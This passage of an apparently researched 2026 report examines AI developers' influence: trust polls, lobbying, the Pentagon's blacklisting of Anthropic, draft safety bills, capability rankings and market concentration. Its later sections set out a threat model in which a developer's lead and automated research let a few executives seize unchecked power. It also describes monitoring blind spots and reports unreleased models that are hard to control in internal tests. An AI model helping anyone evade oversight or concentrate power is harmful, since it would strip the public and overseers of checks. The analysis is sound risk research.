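At least about 24% of adults, or roughly one in three recent users, therefore used AI without trusting its accuracy. This can be sensible when users can judge the result themselves, as with a politer version of an email, or check it elsewhere, as with a tax rule.

Trust may matter more to people who haven't started using AI than to those who already use it. ACSI found that 56% of adults had not recently used an AI platform, and identified reliability and trust in data security as the main barriers. People who do start often use AI daily. Forrest Morgeson, ACSI's director of research emeritus, compares AI platforms with social media, which "never fully lost its users over privacy" but never fully earned their trust either.

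### Whether trust gives a developer influence

Trust can give a developer influence over what its users believe. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells two people that a supplement is safe. The one who trusts the chatbot buys the supplement, while the other looks it up and finds a warning. This suggests that YouGov's accuracy scores are more useful than its preference scores for judging whose answers people would accept. ChatGPT leads on both.

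A developer that loses trust can also lose users, as the wave of ChatGPT uninstalls in March suggests. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, though, the hidden slant made people slightly more suspicious of their chatbot but hardly changed how much they used it.

Companies do not need trust to influence people who depend on them. For example, ticket selling is the fourth most distrusted of the 198 categories that Morning Consult tracks (AI is tenth), but a fan who wants to see a particular band may have only one place to buy a ticket. Similarly, a larger share of people distrust Meta AI (30%) than any other leading AI brand, but Meta can still show it to everyone who opens WhatsApp.

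Businesses may pay little attention to which AI brands the public trusts. Sellers cites a survey of American insurers in which about nine in ten used OpenAI's technology, often because it came with Microsoft Copilot, and 55% used Anthropic's. None used Gemini, the brand the public trusted most in Morning Consult's survey.

Public trust seems to give AI developers the least influence when they advise on policy. 9% of Verasight's respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulating the industry were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the case.

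Yet the public strongly supports some of the policies that developers recommend. In the same survey, 89% wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful AI systems before release, which resembles the outside testing that Anthropic proposes. This agreement isn't evidence of Anthropic's influence, which in Dahl's terms is how much the company changes public support by speaking up. Most of these people might have supported independent review even if Anthropic had opposed it.

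Pollsters can measure how a backer's name changes support for a proposal. Verasight described a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, telling half its respondents that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders and the others only that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Repeating the experiment with a safety rule endorsed by an AI developer would show whether the developer's name raises or lowers support.

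## Influence over governments and governments' power over developers

AI developers try to influence governments by lobbying officials, paying for election campaigns and supplying technology that officials come to rely on. Governments have power over developers because they write the rules, buy the products and can exclude a company from public contracts. The US government used this last power against Anthropic in 2026, with mixed results.

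### Four measures and what they leave out

Lobbying is the easiest form of influence to measure because American companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending each quarter. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, according to Financial Times figures reported in Norwegian in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Larger technology companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in six months. The latest total for OpenAI and Anthropic, from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by reporters at the watchdog group POGO, also includes the chipmaker Nvidia.

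| Company | Period (2026) | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million | digi.no |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million | digi.no |
| Google | January–June | about $6.5 million | digi.no |
| Microsoft | January–June | about $5 million | digi.no |
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million | Gold |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia combined | July–September | about $7.5 million | POGO |

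Tallies of these disclosures don't always agree. POGO reports that the three companies' combined spending rose 23% from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic at $3.17 million for that quarter, which would leave about $2.9 million for Nvidia. But Stan also reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia, which would leave less than about $0.3 million for OpenAI. The two counts probably treat some payments differently, such as fees to outside lobbying firms.

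Federal totals also leave out lobbying in state capitals and through trade associations. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports a total of $20 million for 11 technology companies in the first quarter, with trade associations included.

Election spending is much larger. Five weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, AI developers, their executives and their investors had given over $180 million to political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is roughly ten times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had spent on federal lobbying this year. Some of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and some to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The total misses late spending. It is also hard to divide among developers, because the donors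 include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who don't run any of the five developers.

Government contracts are some evidence that officials rely on a developer, but the value of those contracts can be a poor measure of how much they rely on it. The contract that Anthropic lost in its dispute with the Department of War was worth an estimated $200 million, less than one day's revenue at the company's October run rate. Yet Claude had spread widely through the military, partly because another contractor, the data-analysis company Palantir, had built Claude into its software. The total value of Anthropic's direct contracts would not include the military's use of Claude through Palantir.

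Researchers can also compare new laws with a developer's proposals. This comes closer to measuring results, but a match doesn't prove influence, because the company may have proposed what legislators already intended to do (Dahl's problem of the chameleon).

### Why spending is a poor measure of success

Political spending by companies with opposing aims can cancel out. If one developer spends $50 million to elect supporters of a safety law and another spends $50 million to defeat them, the industry's total is $100 million, but the effect on the law may be close to zero. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy nonprofit, as saying that all the money is against regulation, but POGO adds that companies' positions vary and some favour more oversight.

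Companies also tend to spend more when they are in trouble. Issue One linked the first-quarter spending to major defeats in court. By October, members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, according to a count that POGO cites. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying in the same six months in which the Department of War blacklisted it. Because the threat came before the spending, a simple comparison of spending with results could wrongly suggest that lobbying makes things worse for companies.

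A donor's election record can overstate its influence. If a super PAC mostly supports candidates who would have won anyway, nearly all of them will win, and the donor will look powerful even if its money changed no results.

Private access may matter more than either kind of spending, but outsiders rarely see it. An official who wants to know what a new model can do may call its developer. Disclosures record how much a company spent, but not what its staff said or which sentence of a bill they changed. Anthropic's draft federal bill became public only because Politico obtained a copy.

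### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to require that its AI contracts allow any lawful use of the technology. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Drawing on the court's opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. The company refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk".

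A supply-chain risk, in this sense, is the danger that someone could use a product inside government systems to harm the government. A hostile state might, for example, hide a fault in a router. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the law to deal with such enemies, not with an American company that openly states its terms.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier able to change how Claude behaves could make it stop working during an operation. It cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange.

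On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation covered Claude only when customers used it directly in their contracts with the department. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it left the vast majority of customers unaffected. But President Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

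### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked most of the measures in March and struck them down for good on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which violates the constitutional right to free speech. Under her order, the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, but it could not punish Anthropic outside the contract they disagreed about.

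The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The Act covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that such manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic had told the court that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever.

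Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" in the same list show that Congress meant deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. CCIA, a technology industry trade association, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that the ruling could expose any technology supplier that enforces limits on how the military uses its products. CCIA's members have an interest in a narrow reading, but the majority's definition does seem to cover ordinary suppliers that update their software remotely and restrict its use.

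The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for what the company had said, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would. Morse pointed to three major cases since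 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch.

### What the dispute cost each side

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems to replace Claude, which it was already using, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It planned to remove Claude by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of several systems, as 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of BBC reporting from October. One of these was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence. The department did not give way to Anthropic despite depending on Claude.

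Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first quarter of 2026, when Hegseth issued the designation, and the third, though it might have risen even more without the designation. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Two billion dollars, the least that "billions" can mean, would be about 6% of its revenue from January to September. But the lost business may include sales Anthropic expected in later years, and the company had a reason to emphasise the damage, since it was asking courts for help.

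Growth slowed in the third quarter, but the designation had already been in force for months, so the designation is a less obvious explanation than the unpopular models Mowshowitz blamed.

By Dahl's measure, neither side had much power over the other's main decision. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, and the Pentagon kept its demand and found other suppliers. The clearest effects may be on those suppliers. Henderson pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. A developer that now drops a restriction before anyone asks would be responding to the Pentagon's power as politicians in Gary responded to US Steel's.

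### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and described it as a version of proposals that the company had promoted since June. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises how it would work:

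- Independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and periodically examine each developer and its most advanced models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.
- An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds the bill names would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
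- The federal law would override some state AI laws.

The case for the draft is that it would make outside testing a legal duty and give officials early warning of the worst dangers. A definite threshold would also limit arbitrary decisions. The Pentagon dispute makes such decisions a practical concern, since a government free to block models at will could use that power against a company that had criticised it. Under the draft, the government would have to prove the danger to a court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

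AI safety advocates nevertheless reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim also thinks the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, and that passing it could use up Congress's willingness to regulate AI. The word "imminent" is a problem because, if evaluators found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon but nobody was known to be trying, officials might struggle to prove that the danger was imminent until it was too late.

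The draft of the rival bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have suspended state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Overriding state laws is still an awkward position for Anthropic, which lobbied against a federal ban on state AI regulation in 2025.

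After the backlash, Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. In December Amodei said some congressional offices had asked for the text, his team had gone beyond its task, and he had not read the document himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If his account is right, Anthropic gained a chance to write federal law because legislators asked it for help, a form of influence that lobbying spending does not measure.

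The draft also shows why matching laws to proposals is difficult. Politico found that the draft's language mirrors California's AI laws. If Congress passed the same thresholds, a researcher comparing the law with the draft might credit Anthropic with an idea that Congress could have taken directly from California.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by using fear to get the regulation it wanted. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that he repeated the accusation after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. Amodei had proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also wanted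 developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The safety advocates thought the October draft would restrain developers too little, while Sacks thinks the later plan would restrain Anthropic's competitors too much. His argument has some force because safety rules can take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an assessment cost $20 million, it would take a fifth of the revenue of a developer earning $100 million a year, but only about 0.02% of Anthropic's.

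The waiting period would delay Anthropic's own strongest models, an odd request for a company motivated purely by profit. But if every developer waited equally long, whoever was ahead would probably stay ahead. Whether the plan amounts to capture depends mainly on which companies the rules cover and whether the evaluators are really independent. The October draft is better evidence that commercial interests affect Anthropic's proposals, because a high bar for blocking models directly benefits a company that sells them.

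### How much size helps

Anthropic's commercial success did more to protect it from the government than to give it influence over the government. A developer that earned half its revenue from the military would probably have had to accept Hegseth's terms. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million contract and pay for two court cases. But its high revenue neither led the Pentagon to withdraw the designation nor stopped the backlash against the draft bill.

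The government could have done far more damage to Anthropic through its partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the US military, and Anthropic relies on them for chips and much of its sales. If Hegseth's order to contractors had taken full effect, each of them might have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Judge Lin blocked the order within weeks, so Anthropic's growth since then doesn't show what effect the order would have had. The US government's power to constrain a leading developer therefore depends heavily on the courts.

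Officials in the same government can also disagree about a developer. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist of Anthropic despite remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026). Lutnick's department would register evaluators under Anthropic's draft, so the company was fighting one part of the administration while proposing new duties for another.

The Pentagon's strongest advantage was that OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to take Anthropic's place, so in Emerson's terms it depended little on Anthropic. If all three had refused the same two uses as Anthropic, Hegseth would have had to change his terms or do without the most capable models.

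## Capability leads and the danger of one developer gaining extreme power

The Pentagon could drop Claude because other developers had models nearly as good. A developer's capability lead is how far its best models, released or not, are ahead of its rivals'. A large lead would make the developer much harder to replace. On public tests in late 2026, the leads among the top developers were small. The more serious worry is that one company could extend a small lead internally, with models that outsiders can't test.

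### Rankings of released models

Testers measure a model's capability with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks they can mark. They usually combine several into an index, because each covers only one kind of work. On 27 October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's best model had 50.

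Three weeks later, all three companies had better models on the list. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second with about 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60. Google was still third even though it had gone from eight points behind the leader to two points above October's leading score.

Epoch AI has its own index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the two organisations don't always agree. Their scores for two models from early September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, show how much the order depends on the test:

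| Measure | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, 3 September | 66 | 61 | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | 53 | 53 | Artificial Analysis |
| ECI, all benchmarks | 164 | 166 | Lee |
| ECI, software engineering only | 167 | 164 | Lee |

The first two rows compare the same models, but Fable's five-point lead disappeared after Artificial Analysis changed some of the tests. The two-point difference on the ECI is also weak evidence of a lead, because in Epoch AI's data from June, the uncertainty ranges around two of the highest scores were each more than 11 points wide.

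Rankings of newer models disagree in the same way. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design and finance, though it judged the model bad at software engineering. Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly both near the top in November, but which of them was ahead depends on the type of work.

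### Leads measured in months

A five-point lead means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale, so some researchers convert points into time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it, and counts the days since.

On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

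Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on the ECI since January, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Kimi's position also depends heavily on the test. On 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model had scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, two points above GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, it scored 46 on the new version of the index, 11 points below GPT-6 Astra.

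Most of the new version consists of tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't prepare for. Kimi's developers may have trained it with the public tests in mind, or it may just be bad at the new tasks. Either way, someone relying on the old index would have thought open models had nearly caught up.

Leads among closed models have also been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at a little over three months.

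### Models that outsiders cannot test

These rankings cover publicly available models, and developers have stronger ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described both companies' unreleased models as far more powerful than the released ones, and as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely.

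Anonymous employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and a company can benefit from a reputation for holding back something extraordinary. But there is public evidence too. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. These results show that the unreleased models are very strong in mathematics, but not which company is ahead, or by how much in other work.

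Even in normal times, a developer's staff use a model before its customers do. OpenAI's researchers sharply increased their use of coding agents in late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that this is when they got the model that OpenAI released in early September as GPT-6 Astra. That would be a head start of five or six weeks, a large part of a three-month lead. A developer that releases models quickly can therefore rank above a rival that has a better model but is still testing it.

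Companies may soon keep more of their capabilities hidden. Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and perhaps sell the public products built on them. If they did, the rankings would show which developer leads only among the models that companies were willing to sell.

### How a small lead could become extreme power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group might use AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize a country normally need many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and any of these may refuse. If AI could do their work, the plotters would need far fewer people. An argument that starts from one developer's lead goes like this:

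1. AI models do more and more of the work of AI research, which speeds it up.
2. The developer with the best models gains most from this, so its advantage grows.
3. Rivals can't catch up, and nobody else stops the developer in time.
4. A few people in the company decide who may use its strongest models, and for what.
5. Therefore, those few people could gain power that nobody can check.

The evidence that AI is taking over research work is good but incomplete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had put in less time than the people. OpenAI also announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said it was aiming for an automated researcher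 by March 2028.

More effort from AI agents doesn't necessarily mean more progress, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and more agents don't create more chips. Agents also still need human help. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

A shortage of chips would slow the acceleration but might not prevent it. By Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli uses, ten times as much research labour on the same chips makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55 ≈ 3.5). This assumes the added labour is as good as that of the existing researchers, an assumption that OpenAI's own figures on planning and interventions contradict for now.

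Faster research would favour whoever is ahead, even if everyone sped up equally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a group that is ahead of the rest of the world only because it has got further along the same curve. How much that matters depends on how steep the curve is. Suppose a rival always reaches the leader's level three months later. If capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, the leader is always about 19% ahead:

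2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19

If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same three months would put the leader eight times ahead:

2^3 = 8

A rival that was once a slightly worse alternative would then stop being one, even though it would be no further behind in time than before.

This assumes that the rival stays three months behind, but the record so far suggests that rivals catch up. They hire each other's researchers, study each other's products and rent chips from the same suppliers. Google's jump in November took three weeks. Copying could get faster, since the rival's researchers would have agents as well.

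Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests one reply, which is that developers of closed models could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, an advantage that rivals would find hard to copy. Given what Mills reports, a better reply is that rivals can learn much less from a model that its developer never releases, though they might still hear about its methods from people who change jobs. The claim that rivals can't catch up looks like the weakest step in the argument while developers keep releasing their best models, but it looks considerably stronger if they stop.

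Suppliers could also hold back a developer that became dangerous. Anthropic rents nearly all its chips, so Amazon, Google and SpaceX could refuse it new capacity. They would have to recognise the danger and accept a loss to act on it, which Amazon and Google may be reluctant to do because they own large stakes in Anthropic and would profit from its success. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI are harder to restrain because their parent companies own the data centres, so a three-month lead at DeepMind might be more worrying than the same lead at Anthropic.

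Governments have stronger tools, including courts and police, and the US government was willing to use some of its powers against Anthropic. But officials can act only if they know what a company has, and they may come to rely on that company. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes AI as raising a state's capacity while making its leaders dependent on agents and providers. The Pentagon did give up Claude, but it had three replacements. While its influence lasted, a leading developer could also shape regulation in its own favour or file very broad patents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* identifies both as routes to permanent dominance.

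If a government took over the leading developer's models, a few officials might gain the unchecked power that people had feared the company would have. People already in office can also stage a coup by using the state's forces to stay in power or remove the limits on their power. State intervention would reduce the risk only if courts, legislators or others could check the officials in charge of the models.

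In the last step, a company's power could become the power of a few people in it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to its next model and begin using it to gain power for themselves. Many employees might notice and tell others, as the people who spoke to Mills did. But they can only report what they see, and they can only threaten to stop work that the company still needs them to do. As agents took over the company's research, employees would see less of it and the company would need less of their work.

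### What would give warning

User numbers, revenue and polls would be almost useless for measuring this danger, because a developer could extend its lead without selling anything new. It would be more useful to know how much AI research is done by AI, how far internal models are ahead of released ones, and who is allowed to use the strongest internal models.

Only the first has much public data. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, published by Epoch AI on 5 October, analysed how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. It found that this use had recently been doubling about once a month. The median researcher used about $50 worth a day in April and about $600 worth by late August. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day.

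That trend can't last long. Another year of monthly doubling would take the median researcher from $600 to about $2.5 million a day, and OpenAI doesn't have the chips for it. The dollar figures may also exaggerate the growth in work done. GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If Willison is right that researchers got Astra in late July, part of the jump that followed could reflect the higher price, although Astra needs fewer tokens for many tasks.

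The share of long tasks that agents finish without help and the share of planning they do are better warning signs than the agents' cost, because they show how much a company still needs its researchers. If both shares rose sharply at one developer, its staff would have less power to slow it down.

Outsiders know much less about the gap between internal and released models. OpenAI included an "OpenAI ECI" in a second set of research measures that it published in November. If every developer published dated scores of this kind for its unreleased models, outsiders could see whether the gap was growing, but not why. The gap would widen in the same way whether a developer held back a model because it might help someone build a weapon or because the developer wanted to get ahead of everyone else.

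Keeping a dangerous model inside the company protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it also gives the company's leaders a capability nobody else has. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company is responsible for its own use of its models.

To distinguish the cases, it would help to know how many people can use the strongest model, whether any of them can switch off its safeguards or the monitoring, and whether someone outside the chief executive's control reads the logs. The evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside laboratories could check this. OpenAI thinks the law should require developers to track publicly how far they have automated their own research, but its published measures mostly cover how much its researchers use agents, and an executive could misuse a model without changing those numbers.

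Monitoring one model isn't enough to track a developer's activity. In August, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power that researchers gave to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%, but they offset about 85% of that drop by giving more to other models. An inspector who checked only Astra would have seen a steep fall in activity, even though the total had hardly changed.

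### Who controls each developer

Shareholders' votes help decide who can dismiss the people in charge of a model. Almost nobody can do this at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, owns shares that carry ten votes each, which gave him about 60% of the votes in 2025. Musk controls SpaceX. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also own shares with ten votes each and together held just over half of the votes in 2025, so they can outvote everyone else if they agree.

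OpenAI has no controlling founder. Since it reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares when the reorganisation took place. Investors such as Microsoft can own a large part of OpenAI but cannot choose its board. The foundation's own directors therefore have a great deal of power, and no shareholder can vote them out.

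Anthropic divides control between its founders, who have 50.1% of the general votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The founders can't use their votes to choose the trust's directors. But Anthropic also created a class of shares that lets employees vote on a few specific matters, which means employees could help the founders overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough of the founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

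On paper, control is most concentrated at Meta and SpaceX, where one person can make the decisions, but neither company had a model in Artificial Analysis' top three in November. Concerns about capability apply mainly to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The argument from a growing lead requires one company to have both leading capability and one person in unchecked control. Either group's position could change, since Meta or SpaceX might catch up and Anthropic's founders and employees might use their votes against the trust.

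Formal control can also fail when people test it. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, as they were entitled to do. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of those directors were gone. The employees won because OpenAI couldn't develop its models without them. If AI agents had been doing most of the research, the directors might have ignored the threat and kept Altman out. But a chief executive with such agents could ignore the employees just as easily and, unlike the directors, would have access to the models.

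## Concentration scores and combined rankings

People often summarize comparisons of developers in one of two ways. A concentration score combines all the companies' shares of one thing, such as revenue, into a single number that measures how far a few of them dominate it. A combined ranking turns several indicators into a single score for each company. Both are easy to calculate, but the results depend heavily on choices made before the calculation.

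### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the largest firms. In May 2026 ChatGPT had 46.4% of assistant users, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, counting a person once for each service they use, so the three-firm share was 84.4%. That total would be the same if each firm had about 28%, and it doesn't show which firms are included. Sensor Tower (2026) reports that three assistants accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter, but those three were ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

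The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes account of differences between the leaders. It is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Squaring gives large shares disproportionate weight, so one firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, which is easier to picture than the score.

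American competition agencies use the HHI to judge mergers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger would harm competition if it raises the score by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30% of the market. The companies can try to prove the presumption wrong. A merger of firms with shares a and b raises the score by 2ab, so a firm with 20% buying one with 5% adds 200 points.

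The figure of 1,800 dates from 1982, but the agencies raised the threshold for presuming harm to 2,500 in 2010 and lowered it back to 1,800 in 2023, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 version, according to The Global Legal Post's *United States Market Insights*. The threshold applies only to mergers, so a developer doesn't break the law simply by operating in a market that scores above 1,800.

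For chatbot users in May, the three largest services give:

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² ≈ 3,026

Every other assistant had less than 5%, according to Tech Digest's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% as AI competition intensifies*. The remaining 15.6% adds almost nothing to the score if many tiny services share it, and about 75 points if three services with just under 5% each hold nearly all of it. The full score is therefore between about 3,030 and 3,100.

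ChatGPT's 81% share of sessions adds about 6,560 points to the concentration score. Its five rivals in that count each had less than 10%, so together they add about 70 to 180 points.

| What the shares divide | Companies or services included | HHI | Equal firms that would give this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, May 2026 | All assistants | 3,030–3,100 | 3.3 |
| Website visits, October 2026 | Seven chatbots | 3,970 | 2.5 |
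| Sessions, September 2026 | Six chatbots | 6,600–6,700 | 1.5 |
| Run-rate revenue, autumn 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | 5,280 | 1.9 |
| Compute used, December 2025 | Five developers | 2,215 | 4.5 |

All five scores are above 1,800, but the compute score is below the 2,500 threshold that the agencies used until 2023. The revenue score uses each company's latest reported figure.

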